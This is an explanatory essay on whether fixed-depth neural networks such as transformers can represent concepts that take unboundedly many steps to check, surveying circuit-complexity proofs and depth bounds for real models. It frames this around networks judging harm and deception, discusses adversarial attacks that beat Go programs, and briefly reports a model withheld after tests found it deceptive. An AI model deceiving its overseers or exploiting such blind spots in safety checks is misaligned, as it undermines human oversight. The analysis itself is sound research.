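# Can fixed-depth neural networks represent the unbounded concepts that safety depends on?

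## The argument and the terms it uses

Neural networks underlie today's language models, image recognisers and Go-playing programs. Nearly all of them pass their input through a fixed number of stages, called layers, whether the input is one sentence or a whole book. Some researchers think this design limits which concepts a network can represent. Certain concepts have a short definition but take more and more steps to check as the case gets larger, so a device that always performs the same number of steps can't finish the check once the case is large enough. If harm and deception are concepts of this kind, then a network trained to avoid harm or spot deception relies on an approximation, and an adversary could search for cases where the approximation fails.

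### Layers, circuits and programs

A layer turns one list of numbers into another. Each number in the new list is a weighted sum of numbers in the old one, put through a simple function such as "replace anything negative with zero". Training adjusts the weights slightly, over a great many examples, until the outputs improve. A forward pass is one run of an input through all the layers. A network with L layers computes f_L(… f_2(f_1(x)) …), where x is the input and each f is one layer. In a language model, one forward pass yields one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A longer text increases the total work, because every layer has more numbers for the hardware to process in parallel, but the number of layers stays the same. A network is called fixed-depth when its number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the input.

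In written testimony to the US Senate, Stuart Russell described deep neural networks as "essentially circuits with billions or trillions of adjustable parameters" (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023). A circuit in this sense is a set of simple gates wired so that signals run from input to output without looping back. Its depth is the length of the longest path a signal can take. Programs, by contrast, can contain loops or recursion (a definition that refers to itself), so the same few lines may run ten times on a small input and ten million times on a large one.

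Take the concept "connected to". Given some points, and links between some pairs of them, a program can define it in two lines:

- x is connected to y if x and y share a link.
- x is connected to y if x shares a link with some point z, and z is connected to y.

The second line uses the word it is defining, so the definition holds for five points or five million. A working version also keeps a list of points already visited, because otherwise it could circle a closed loop forever.

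A circuit has to unroll the recursion into rounds. The input gives it all the paths of one link. Each round can extend every path found so far by one link, using the rule that x reaches y if x already reaches some z and z has a link to y. Suppose five points A, B, C, D and E stand in a row, each linked to the next, and the circuit has two rounds. It finds paths of up to three links, so it correctly reports that A is connected to D but wrongly reports that A is not connected to E. A third round fixes this error, but if a sixth point is added to the end of the row, the circuit will miss the path from A to that point.

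Unrolling takes fewer rounds if the circuit joins any two paths it has already computed, instead of adding one link per round. Each round then doubles the reach, so nine rounds cover paths of 512 links, more than enough for the 361 points of a Go board, and twenty are enough for a million points. This requires a wider circuit. On a Go board, each doubling takes about 47 million AND gates, one for every choice of x, y and z. The depth needed to compute "connected to" still grows without limit, but very slowly, and much of the later argument depends on how slowly.

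### Russell's position

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has contrasted circuits with richer languages for years. On the AI Futures podcast in February 2026, he called programs "massively more expressive and capable than circuits", according to a written summary of the episode, Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026). In his account, the field has trained circuits almost exclusively since 2012 and has used scale to cover up their shortcomings. Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) lists "the expressive limitations of circuit-based representations" among six reasons to expect a swing back towards systems built on logic and probability theory within the decade. He added that this view was far from universally shared.

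Read literally, the podcast remark is too strong, because for inputs of any one size, some circuit does whatever a given program does. The program's advantage is that one short text covers every size. Russell's *Unifying Logic and Probability* (2015) illustrates this with the rules of chess. They fill about one page in first-order logic, which can make a statement about all pieces and squares at once. They fill about 100,000 pages in propositional logic, which must spell out each case, and about 10^38 pages in the language of finite automata, machines defined by a list of all their states. Russell groups Boolean circuits with propositional logic. But the comparison is about length, not depth, and Russell uses it to argue that a system has a better chance of learning a description if it is concise.

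In his Senate testimony, Russell said that language models cannot deliberate at length before producing output because they process the input through "a fixed number of circuit layers". He said this gives them trouble with complex plans, and noted that many groups were already looking for ways around it. He was describing the chatbots of 2023. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer gain extra steps by doing so.

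In the same testimony, Russell gave a different explanation for the defeat of superhuman Go programs by an average human player, saying that deep learning systems may fail to generalise to situations unlike their training data. This explanation concerns training and would apply to a network of any depth. The Go failures and the inexpressiveness of circuits both came up in March 2023, when Russell and the scientist Gary Marcus were guests on the podcast episode *The Trouble with AI* (Harris, 2023). Summify's machine-made digest, also titled *The Trouble with AI*, lists both topics but does not reliably separate Russell's points from Marcus's, so it is weak evidence that Russell himself attributes the Go failures to the inexpressiveness of circuits.

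As an alternative, Russell proposes building AI from probabilistic programs. *Stuart Russell*, a page about his project from its funder, Schmidt Sciences, presents this approach as a route to interpretable and provably safe systems. A probabilistic program is an ordinary program that makes random choices and so defines how likely different situations are. For example, one can write a program that rolls three dice, fix the total at 13, and ask how likely it is that the second die is even (the answer is 4/7). *Unifying Logic and Probability* conceded in 2015 that general-purpose methods for answering such questions ran too slowly for most real uses. Russell's safety case for this approach does not depend on expressiveness either, so it would hold even if the depth limit turned out to be harmless. In a 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he argued that engineers could analyse such a system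 part by part, as they do an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

### The five premises

None of these statements by Russell applies the depth limit to harm or deception. An argument that does so needs five premises:

1. One forward pass of a fixed-depth network computes only shallow functions, meaning functions that circuits of some fixed depth and reasonable size can compute at every input length.
2. Harm and deception are not shallow.
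3. So a fixed-depth network holds at best an approximation of them.
4. The approximation fails on unusual inputs, or on inputs that an adversary has chosen.
5. Such failures matter for safety.

Premise 1 is a matter for mathematical proof. It specifies a "reasonable size" because a circuit only two gates deep can compute anything if it is allowed to list every case. Computer scientists sort problems into classes by the depth and size of circuit they need, and the proofs show where a forward pass falls among these classes. The proofs cover a single pass of the network and don't directly apply to a larger system that calls the network repeatedly. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is such a system. It explores a tree of possible moves and runs its networks along the way.

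Premise 2 depends on what harm and deception are, so no experiment on a network can settle it. Settling it requires definitions precise enough to work out how much computation it takes to check them. The premise has some intuitive appeal, since whether a spill harms a town may depend on a chain of causes with any number of links, and whether a remark deceives may depend on what the speaker believes about the listener's beliefs. But many harms involve only one causal link, and even if a definition makes harm deep in general, most actual cases can still be shallow.

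Premise 3 follows logically from the two before it, but only if "more than an approximation" is read strictly. The quality of the approximation is an empirical question. Researchers can train networks on tasks with known answers and measure the errors, or look inside a language model for signals that track harm or deception.

The argument is most open to challenge at the step to premise 4. An approximation might fail only on inputs larger than anyone will ever supply, in which case premise 3 would be true but would not support premise 4. The evidence on premise 4 comes from tests on inputs longer than those in training and from deliberate attacks. The best-known attack is the one on Go programs in *Adversarial policies in Go* (Wang, Gleave, Russell and colleagues, 2023). Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used it to win 14 out of 15 games against a top program, as Marcus reports in *David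 beats Go-liath*. A successful attack shows that the network represented something imperfectly, but it does not show that lack of depth was the reason.

Premise 5 rests on how people use these systems. Developers already use judgements about deception to decide which models to release. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports that OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. When a network makes such judgements, its errors have consequences. How serious they are depends on what else could catch the errors, such as a human reviewer, a second model, or more time to think.

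### Expressivity, learnability and need

People on both sides of this debate switch between three claims that require different evidence. The first, expressivity, is about what a kind of network could compute under some setting of its weights. The second, learnability, is about whether training on a given kind of data finds that setting. The third, need, is about how many steps the task takes on inputs of the size that occur in practice.

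The concept "connected to" shows the difference between what a network can represent and what it learns in training. Expressivity is limited because no network of fixed depth that works by the unrolling described above can decide connection for every number of points. On a Go board nine doublings are enough, but a network with enough depth for nine may still not learn to use them. A programmer writes the rule once, whereas each layer of an ordinary network has its own weights, so training has to find a version of the rule separately for each layer that uses it. If most groups of stones in the training games are small and compact, a cruder rule that uses only nearby stones will score almost as well, and training is unlikely to replace it with the full rule.

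Russell's remark about a "fixed number of circuit layers" concerns expressivity. In a set of expert predictions for 2026 that Jason Pohl reported for Berkeley, Russell also wrote of "clear theoretical limits" on the ability of language models to learn straightforward concepts efficiently, which is a claim about learnability. The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. More or better training data might fix a failure of learning, but no amount of data will fix a failure of expressivity, which calls for more layers, repeated passes or a different kind of system.

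### What "faithfully represent" could mean

Three standards are in play when someone says that a network does or does not faithfully represent a concept.

The strictest standard is being right on every input. Computer scientists call this the worst case, and most impossibility proofs use it. A network that gives a single wrong answer, on an input of any size, fails this standard. Premises 1 and 2, if both are true, together establish that a fixed-depth network fails it. But this failure may mean little, since the one wrong answer could be on an input too large to fit in any computer.

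A looser standard, the average case, requires a network to be right on most inputs. Whether it meets this standard depends on where the inputs come from. A network that is right on 99.9 per cent of the positions in ordinary Go games may be wrong on nearly all the positions that an attacker steers towards. A worst-case impossibility proof shows that a network must be wrong on some input, but showing that it is often wrong takes a separate proof or experiment.

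The last standard is whether the network gets the right answer for the right reason. Russell described a failure to meet it in an interview, Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*. Image classifiers had reached about 98 per cent accuracy on a well-known benchmark, against roughly 95 per cent for trained humans. Researchers at MIT then found that in many cases a classifier did just as well when given only a few pixels around the picture's border and none of the object. It had learned to associate backgrounds with objects in the training set. Russell worried that a car's vision system might recognise stop signs in the same way, and miss one against an unfamiliar background.

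A model that is right for the right reason on some inputs can still be wrong on others. The two-round circuit for "connected to" uses the correct procedure but stops after two rounds, so it gets A and E wrong. Its errors are predictable, because anyone who knows the number of rounds knows which paths are too long for it. The border-reading classifier's errors can't be predicted this way, although it may well score better on a standard benchmark.

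## Proofs about what one forward pass cannot compute

Premise 1 is that a single forward pass computes only shallow functions. Computer scientists have proved a precise version of this for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They have had less success proving that a transformer can't solve particular problems in one pass. Most impossibility results in the field assume that two classes of problem are different, which most researchers believe but which has not been proved.

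### The classes

A circuit takes inputs of only one length, so solving a problem for inputs of every length requires a family of circuits, one for each length n. Theorists classify problems by how fast the circuits in the family must grow as n increases. In the three circuit classes relevant here, the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

- AC0 allows constant depth and uses AND, OR and NOT gates. An AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs.
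- TC0 is AC0 with majority gates added. A majority gate outputs 1 when at least half of its inputs are 1.
- NC1 lets the depth grow with the logarithm of n, but each gate takes at most two inputs.

Three more classes come from ordinary step-by-step computation.

- L contains the problems that a computer can solve with a working memory of about log n bits. That is enough to hold a few positions in the input, but not to copy it.
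- NL has the same memory limit but lets the computer guess. The answer counts as yes if some series of guesses leads to yes.
- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n.

In their survey of the field, Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, set out how these classes nest:

AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P

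Each class contains everything to its left, but only the first is known to be strictly smaller than the next. In 1984 Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity (whether the number of 1s in a string is odd), which is easy with majority gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that even TC0 and P could still turn out to be equal.

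If a circuit family may use an unrelated circuit for each input length, it can solve problems that no algorithm solves. Suppose the input is a string of n ones, and the question is whether the nth computer program ever halts. No algorithm answers this for every n, but for each n the answer is a fixed yes or no, which a trivial circuit can output. To exclude such families, theorists require that one program with very little memory can print the circuit for any given n. A family that meets this condition is "uniform", and only uniform classes compare sensibly with L and P.

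### Why a transformer fits inside TC0

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token of its input. Each layer has two parts. The attention part gives every token a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, with weights that depend on how well each token matches the one receiving the average. The feedforward part then transforms each token's vector separately.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that uniform TC0 circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision. Logarithmic precision means that everything stored for one token fits into c log n bits, where c is a constant and n is the number of tokens in the text. Some limit is necessary because a number with unlimited digits could hold the entire text. This limit is fairly generous, since 20 bits are enough to identify any position in a text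 of a million tokens.

The proof relies on a lookup table. A value of c log n bits has at most n^c possible settings, so a circuit can list them all, with one AND gate for each setting and one OR gate for each bit of the result. This takes a depth of 3 whatever the function is, and a number of gates that grows only as a power of n. One layer of a transformer then takes five steps:

1. Look up the match score for every pair of tokens (depth 3).
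2. Add up the n scores for each token, to get the total that the weights have to be divided by.
3. Look up each token's weighted contribution (depth 3).
4. Add up the n contributions.
5. Look up the result of the feedforward part (depth 3).

The two sums are the only steps that involve more than a handful of values at once, which is why the circuit needs majority gates. Adding n short numbers is essentially counting how many have a 1 in each binary place, and majority gates can do this in some constant depth s. The circuit processes all the tokens in parallel, so each layer adds 9 + 2s to the depth. Preparing the input adds 3 more, so the circuit for a transformer with d layers has depth 3 + (9 + 2s)d, regardless of the length of the text. For a hundred layers, that is 903 + 200s.

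The number of gates depends on the text's length n, and "a fixed power of n" can be very large. If each token's vector holds 1,000 numbers of 16 bits, a table with a row for every possible vector has 2^16,000 rows, which is about n^800 for a text of a million tokens. The theorem describes how circuits grow with n but doesn't give a practical way to build one. It also doesn't cover chain of thought, in which a model reads back its own output.

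Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. Developers chose transformers because their parallelism makes training at a huge scale possible, and a constant-depth circuit is the extreme case of parallel computation. Merrill and Sabharwal also mentioned that the restriction might help learning by ruling out needlessly complicated solutions, but said they had no evidence for this.

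Their proof extends beyond transformers. It doesn't use the formula for attention, and Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023) remark in *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* that it applies to a much more general class of networks. Convolutional networks, the usual design for image recognisers and Go programs, are a simple case. At each point of the image or board, a convolutional layer computes a weighted sum over a small window and applies a simple function to it. With bounded precision, a lookup table can compute the result for each window. If the network also averages over the whole board, majority gates can compute the average, so a fixed number of such layers stays within TC0. Without the averaging, the network is weaker, because after L layers with three-by-three windows, the output at a point depends only on points within L steps of it.

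### Counting, and the awkward case of parity

A fixed-depth network can count, because counting is built into TC0. A transformer can do it with one attention step. If a token attends equally to every position in a length-n string of 0s and 1s, it receives the average k/n, where k is the number of 1s. Comparing this average with one half shows whether 1s are the majority.

Parity is also in TC0. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) describes a two-layer network from the 1980s that computes it. If k is the number of 1s in a string of length n, the first layer has n units, which test whether k is at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to n. The second layer adds the first result, subtracts the second, adds the third, and so on. For k = 3 this gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which means k is odd. This network needs more units for longer strings, whereas a transformer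 has to use the same weights at every length.

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved two results about parity. One concerns hard attention, a simplified design in which each attention unit attends only to the best-matching token. Hahn showed that fixing a small share of the input bits in the right way can draw all the attention to them, leaving the output dependent on only a constant number of the remaining bits, however long the string is. Flipping one of the ignored bits changes the parity but not the output, so a hard-attention transformer must get some long strings wrong. The proof relies on no unproven conjecture and holds at any numerical precision.

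The other result concerns soft attention, the averaging kind that real models use. In an average over n tokens, no single token has a share much larger than 1/n. If the remaining operations are smooth, meaning that a small change in input causes only a proportionally small change in output, then flipping one bit changes the final output by on the order of 1/n. But flipping one bit always changes the correct answer, so as strings get longer, the outputs for odd and even strings move closer together and the network's confidence falls towards 50%.

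Chiang and Cholak built a two-layer transformer that recognises parity at every length, though its confidence falls as the string gets longer. Its first layer computes k/n, the fraction of bits that are 1, and then marks the position whose number is k. Its second layer has two attention units, one favouring odd positions and the other even ones, and the difference between their outputs shows whether the marked position is odd or even. For even n, the final output is 2 tanh(c)/n², positive if k is odd and negative if k is even, where c is a positive constant. In tests on strings of up to 1,000 bits, the transformer made no mistakes, but its margin shrank as the formula predicts. Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a fixed size, can restore the margin because it isn't smooth near zero, but it does so fully only without the small constant that programmers add for numerical stability.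 *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) later gave a three-layer construction in which nothing has to change with the length of the string.

So soft attention can express parity, but Chiang and Cholak found that training does not reach their solution. Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved a theorem that helps explain why in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*. They defined a function's sensitivity as the number of single-bit flips that change its answer, averaged over all strings of length n. This number is n for parity, grows with the square root of n for majority, and is 1 for "what is the first bit?" They showed that if a transformer computes a function as sensitive as parity, its weights are at an isolated point, where a tiny random change to them changes many of its answers on long inputs. Training is therefore unlikely to find such weights. Circuit classes don't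 capture this limit on learnability, since parity and majority are both in TC0.

Real hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits, however long the text is, so what a transformer can express depends on how it rounds. If attention weights are rounded before they are added, the transformer can't average over a long enough text, because the equal weight of 1/n on each of n tokens rounds to zero. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) works out exactly what soft-attention transformers of fixed precision can compute when they have no information about position except that each token attends only to earlier ones. They can check conditions built up from "this symbol occurred earlier", such as whether an a, a b and a c appear in that order. These are exactly the patterns that a finite automaton can check without ever returning to a state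 it has left. Such transformers can't compute parity, because that requires an automaton that keeps switching between "odd so far" and "even so far".

Chiang, Cholak and Pillay made an assumption more favorable to transformers, that the hardware computes each average exactly and rounds it afterwards. Transformers can then still compare counts, for example to check whether a string has twice as many 1s as 0s, but they cannot compute parity. The proof shows that every such transformer with the usual sinusoidal position codes can be reduced to a fixed list of linear comparisons between counts. Suppose we change 0s to 1s one at a time, at positions that share the same code. Each comparison can switch between true and false at most twice, while parity switches at every step, so on a long enough string parity switches more times than the whole list can. Kolaitis and Sengupta place constant-precision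 transformers in AC0, which cannot even compute majority. That is correct if the rounding happens during the addition, but not if it happens afterwards.

### Connection

The concept "connected to" has an undirected version, where links work both ways, and a directed version, where they work only one way. A computer that may guess can solve the directed version with very little memory. It holds the current point, guesses the next link, and answers yes if it reaches the target. This puts the directed version in NL. Omer Reingold found a method for the undirected version that also uses very little memory but needs no guessing, which puts that version in L.

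Both problems are complete for their classes, which means that a very shallow circuit can translate any other problem in the class into a question about connection. A TC0 circuit for undirected connection would therefore give TC0 circuits for everything in L, and one for directed connection would do the same for NL. So if TC0 is smaller than L, no fixed-depth transformer with logarithmic precision can decide undirected connection at every size, and if TC0 is smaller than NL, the same holds for directed connection. Most researchers expect TC0 to be smaller than both classes. Even if the classes were equal, transformers might still fail, because Merrill and Sabharwal proved only that they can do no more than TC0 circuits. The circuit that joins paths in pairs doesn't settle whether a fixed depth is enough, since it shows only that a depth growing as log n is enough. Merrill and Sabharwal also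 use completeness to show that whatever one forward pass computes is no harder than undirected connection.

In a small example of such a translation, a string of n bits becomes two rows of n + 1 points each. Each 0 links the two points at its position to the next points in their own rows, and each 1 links them to the next points in the opposite rows. The top-left point is then connected to the top-right point exactly when the number of 1s is even. For the string 101, the path from the top-left point goes to the bottom row, stays there for one step, and returns to the top.

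So anyone who can decide connection can also decide parity. AC0 circuits provably cannot compute parity, so they cannot decide connection either, and this time the proof does not rely on a conjecture. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, hard-attention transformers recognise only problems in AC0, so none of them can decide connection for inputs of every size. It remains open whether soft-attention transformers, which can count, can decide connection.

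### Brackets, formulas and shuffles

A recursive definition does not by itself put a concept out of reach of a fixed-depth network, even though recursion is the feature that most makes it look that way. One example is checking whether a string such as ([]) has properly nested brackets. The definition is recursive, since a nested string may contain other nested strings to any depth, but TC0 circuits can check it by counting. The level at any position is the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed. The partner of a closing bracket is the nearest earlier bracket that opened the level it closes. A circuit can find all the partners at once and compare their types. In ([)], the first closing bracket is round but closes the second level, which a square bracket opened, so the string fails.

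Transformers can use this method too. Strobl and colleagues cite a construction by Yao and others that handles any number of bracket types, given logarithmic precision and suitable position encodings. Precision matters here, as it did with parity. Li and Cotterell showed that the fixed-precision transformers they studied cannot recognise nested brackets even when the nesting depth is bounded.

Two statements in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) are mistaken as general claims about expressivity: that constant-depth transformers cannot add multi-digit numbers, and that they cannot recognise nested languages. Addition is even easier than bracket matching. The carry into a column depends only on the nearest column to its right whose digits do not add up to nine, because a sum of nine passes on whatever carry comes in. AC0 circuits can find that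 column for every position at once. The survey also cites experiments in which trained models failed on sums longer than those in training, but these are evidence about learnability rather than expressivity.

Evaluating a nested formula such as ((true AND false) OR (NOT false)) takes more than matching its brackets, because each inner part has to be evaluated before the part that contains it. In 1987 Samuel Buss proved that evaluating such formulas is complete for NC1. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, then no transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can evaluate all of them.

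David Barrington found a problem of the same difficulty that has no visible nesting. Given five objects in a row and a long list of shuffles, the problem is to decide whether the shuffles return every object to where it started. A person with the objects on a table could do this easily, because only the current order matters. The problem is still complete for NC1, because shuffles can imitate logic gates.

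Let S be the shuffle that moves the object in place 1 to place 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5, and 5 to 1. Let T be the shuffle that moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2, and 2 to 1. Suppose we perform S, then T, then S backwards, then T backwards. The object that starts in place 1 goes to 2, then to 1, then to 5, then to 3. The same four steps take the object that starts in place 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4, and 4 to 1, so every object ends up in a new place.

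The shuffles can be made to depend on two statements, p and q. S and its reverse are performed only if p is true, and T and its reverse only if q is true. If p is false, only T and its reverse are left, and they cancel. The same happens with S if q is false. So the objects move only when both statements are true, and the four shuffles compute "p and q". Adding one fixed shuffle at the end, which undoes the combined move, turns this into "not both". Any logic circuit can be built from "not both" gates. One gate can be put inside another by replacing S or T with a whole sequence of four shuffles, with the places relabelled to fit.

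Each level of gates quadruples the length of the list, so a circuit of depth log₂ n becomes a list of only about n² shuffles. If constant-depth circuits could follow shuffles of five objects, they could therefore evaluate every circuit in NC1. NC1 circuits can follow the shuffles by combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 shuffles.

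S and T belong to the 60 rearrangements of five objects that consist of an even number of swaps. Mathematicians call this set A5 and the problem the A5 word problem. With four objects or fewer the trick fails, because nesting it a few times always produces sequences that cancel, and TC0 circuits can then follow the shuffles. For premise 2, this means that a concept's depth depends on whether each step needs the result of the one before, in a way that no shortcut such as counting can remove, and not on whether its definition is recursive. The brackets, for example, have a recursive definition but are not deep.

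### Which results depend on conjectures

The table lists problems that one pass of a fixed-depth transformer with logarithmic precision cannot solve at every size if the conjecture in the last column is true.

| Problem | Complete for | Conjecture needed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating Boolean formulas; following shuffles of five objects | NC1 | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Connection through two-way links | L | TC0 ≠ L |
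| Connection through one-way links | NL | TC0 ≠ NL |
| Deciding whether a set of if–then rules leads to a contradiction | P | TC0 ≠ P |

The conjectures towards the bottom are safer. If TC0 differs from NC1, it also differs from every larger class, but it could equal NC1 and still differ from P. The claim about if–then rules, which only needs TC0 to differ from P, is therefore more likely to hold than the claim about shuffles, which needs TC0 to differ from NC1.

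Some concepts do not appear in any such table. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) examines how a student's knowledge of a topic depends on its prerequisites, and on theirs in turn, which seems unbounded in the relevant sense. The paper separates what is known without conjectures from what is not, and whether general TC0 circuits can compute this dependence remains open. The same could easily be true of other concepts that intuitively "need many steps".

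Unconditional proofs are rare because they can imply results that theorists have failed to prove for decades. Hahn observed, for example, that proving soft-attention transformers unable to evaluate Boolean formulas would also prove that a constant-depth class of threshold circuits is smaller than NC1. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested gathering evidence instead, by training a transformer on a problem thought to separate TC0 from NC1. If the transformer then solved much harder cases perfectly, that would hint that the problem is in TC0 after all. A failure would be weaker evidence, since training also fails to find a solution for parity.

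No fixed-depth transformer with logarithmic precision can compute the permanent of every grid of numbers, and this result is unconditional. The permanent is the sum of the products from every way of choosing one entry from each row and each column and multiplying the chosen entries. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that uniform TC0 circuits cannot compute it, under a strict definition of uniformity. Strobl and colleagues report that Merrill and Sabharwal later tightened their theorem to meet that definition, so Allender's result applies to these transformers. We learn little from this about depth in particular, because theorists believe that ordinary programs cannot compute the permanent in any reasonable time either.

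*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) gives a more informative result about decoder-only transformers, the type used in today's chatbots, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The task is a chain of L lookups. The prompt contains L tables followed by a query, and the entry found in each table determines where to look in the next. The prompt gives the tables in reverse order, so the table needed last comes first. The network must process that table without information about which entry will matter, because that information comes later in the text.

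Chen and colleagues treated the layers as rounds of messages between the parts of the prompt. They showed that if the messages are short, many different versions of the early tables result in the same messages reaching the end of the prompt, even after L rounds. Some of these versions require different answers, so the network must get some of them wrong. An L-layer decoder can succeed only if its width (the number of attention units times the size of each times the number of bits per value) grows as a power of n. With one more layer, the width needs to grow only as a power of log n. A single layer is also enough if the network can write down its intermediate results.

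The proof avoids the old obstacle because it depends on the one-way flow of information in a decoder. Chen and colleagues showed that a comparable bound for encoders, where every token can attend to every other, would imply a breakthrough in circuit complexity. An encoder can also complete the same chain of lookups with only about log L layers.

The theorem has two weaknesses as support for premise 1. First, it applies only to prompts far longer than any used in practice. For two layers, it rules out widths up to n^(1/256), where n is the number of tokens in the prompt, so it covers even a width of 2 only when the prompt has at least 2^256 tokens. Second, the hard task changes with the network. Ten narrow layers cannot compute a chain of ten lookups, but eleven can, so the theorem does not identify a single concept that no fixed-depth network can compute.

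## What the proofs allow on inputs of realistic size

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated how long a prompt must be before the theorem of Chen and colleagues applies to a real model. For a 28-layer model from Alibaba's Qwen family, the answer is about 10^(10^34.4) tokens. The results that place transformers in TC0 imply that, if the usual conjectures hold, a fixed network must fail somewhere as inputs grow without limit, but they do not give a length at which the failures start.

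For any finite set of inputs, some fixed network gets every answer right, if only by listing every case. But listing is impractical, since 100 points have 4,950 possible two-way links, and a list of every way to link them would need 2^4950 entries, or about 10^1490. The practical question is how many layers a network needs to compute the answers while keeping its other dimensions reasonable.

### Doubling inside a transformer

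Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, answered this for the concept "connected to". They took the circuit that joins paths in pairs and built it out of transformer layers. For n points, the input has one token for each ordered pair of points, showing whether a link leads from the first to the second. After these come n³ blank tokens, one for each triple of points, which serve as working space. Two layers then double the length of the paths that the network has found:

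1. The token for each triple (i, k, j) looks up two pairs, and records whether known paths lead both from i to k and from k to j.
2. The token for each pair (i, j) attends to all the triples that start at i and end at j, and records whether any midpoint k worked.

Another 17 layers come before the doubling. A token starts out knowing only its position in the text, and the network has to work out by division which pair or triple that position stands for. One layer at the end reads off the entry for the two points in question. A network with d layers can therefore decide connection among n points, through one-way or two-way links, whenever

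18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ ≤ d,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 32 layers there is room for seven doublings, which is enough for 128 points. With 80 layers there is room for 31, enough for 2.1 billion. Merrill and Sabharwal also state a simpler bound, n ≤ 2^((d−20)/2), which gives 64 points and 1.07 billion. It is lower because it allows for the most that rounding up can cost.

In these formulas, n is the number of points, not tokens. The input has n² + n³ tokens, plus up to 2n more to name the two points, so an input of a million tokens can describe at most 99 points. Deciding whether two of 99 points are connected takes 32 layers, so a 32-layer network is deep enough for every input in this format that fits into a million tokens. An input with 2.1 billion points would need about 10^28 tokens.

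A prompt that lists the links is far more compact. A million tokens could describe a few hundred thousand links, and a path that long takes 18 or 19 doublings. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) gives a separate construction whose depth also grows only logarithmically with input size, while its width grows as a small power of input size.

Some attention units in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction use text both before and after a token, while a chatbot's use only earlier text. The construction needs this because its pair tokens take information from triple tokens that come after them. Adding a new block of blank tokens for each round, after the previous block, would remove this need but make the input several times longer.

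### Following a state through a text

The second problem Merrill and Sabharwal studied is recognising regular languages, the patterns that a finite automaton can check by reading a text once from left to right. Examples include parity and following shuffles of five objects. The network again combines neighbours in pairs. If the designer knows the maximum length in advance, each level of pairing takes four layers, and d layers are enough for n tokens whenever 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 ≤ d. So 32 layers cover 64 tokens and 80 layers cover 262,144. The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it doesn't round log₂ n up.

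Here n counts tokens, so we can compare it directly with prompt length. The table applies both formulas to the layer counts of some open-weight models. GLM-5.4, released in November 2026, has 78 distinct layers (Raschka, *LLM Architecture Gallery*), Kimi K3 has 93 (Raschka, 2026, *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*), and Qwen3.8 27B has 64 (SemiAnalysis, *Inference Dashboard*).

| Layers | Model | Connection: points covered | Regular languages: tokens covered |
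|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | OLMo 7B, smallest Llama 3.1 | 128 | 64 |
| 64 | Qwen3.8 27B | 8.4 million | 16,384 |
| 78 | GLM-5.4 | 1.07 billion | 262,144 |
| 80 | Llama 3.1 70B | 2.1 billion | 262,144 |
| 93 | Kimi K3 | 137 billion | 4.2 million |

For connection, prompt length becomes the limit well before depth does. For regular languages, depth might be the limit. Qwen3.8 27B accepts prompts of about 262,000 tokens, sixteen times as many as the formula covers at that model's depth, and by the same formula a million tokens would take 85 layers. But the formulas give a number of layers that is sufficient, and another construction might need fewer.

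The table also overstates what the proofs guarantee for the newer models, because both constructions assume that every layer can look back at any earlier token. In Qwen3.8 27B, 48 of the 64 layers carry a running summary of the text forward instead, as do 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3. That leaves 16 and 24 layers that fit the constructions. The connection formula guarantees nothing with 16 layers and 8 points with 24. These models might still succeed, since the summary layers also contribute to the computation, but the formulas no longer show that they could. GLM-5.4 runs 28 of its layers twice, for a total of 106 layer passes per token, but attention on the second pass has a window of only 128 tokens.

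Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers to follow shuffles of five objects, using 100 million sequences with lengths up to 1,024. They kept the width at 512 and varied the depth from 6 to 24 layers. For each depth, they recorded the longest stretch that the best network could follow with at least 95 per cent accuracy. The results lie close to the line d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8, where d is the depth and n is the length, so doubling the length requires about five more layers, compared with four in the construction. By that line, 24 layers can follow about 310 shuffles. The construction guarantees only 16 at that depth, but for every sequence rather than 95 per cent of them.

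### Why width is a poor substitute

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that width mostly can't replace depth, though width would be more convenient to add because modern hardware does the work within a layer in parallel. If the depth is fixed and the width, or the number of blank tokens, grows as any fixed power of n, the network still fits inside TC0. Under the usual conjectures, the width or the number of blank tokens would have to grow faster than every power of n for the network to decide connection or follow shuffles at every length.

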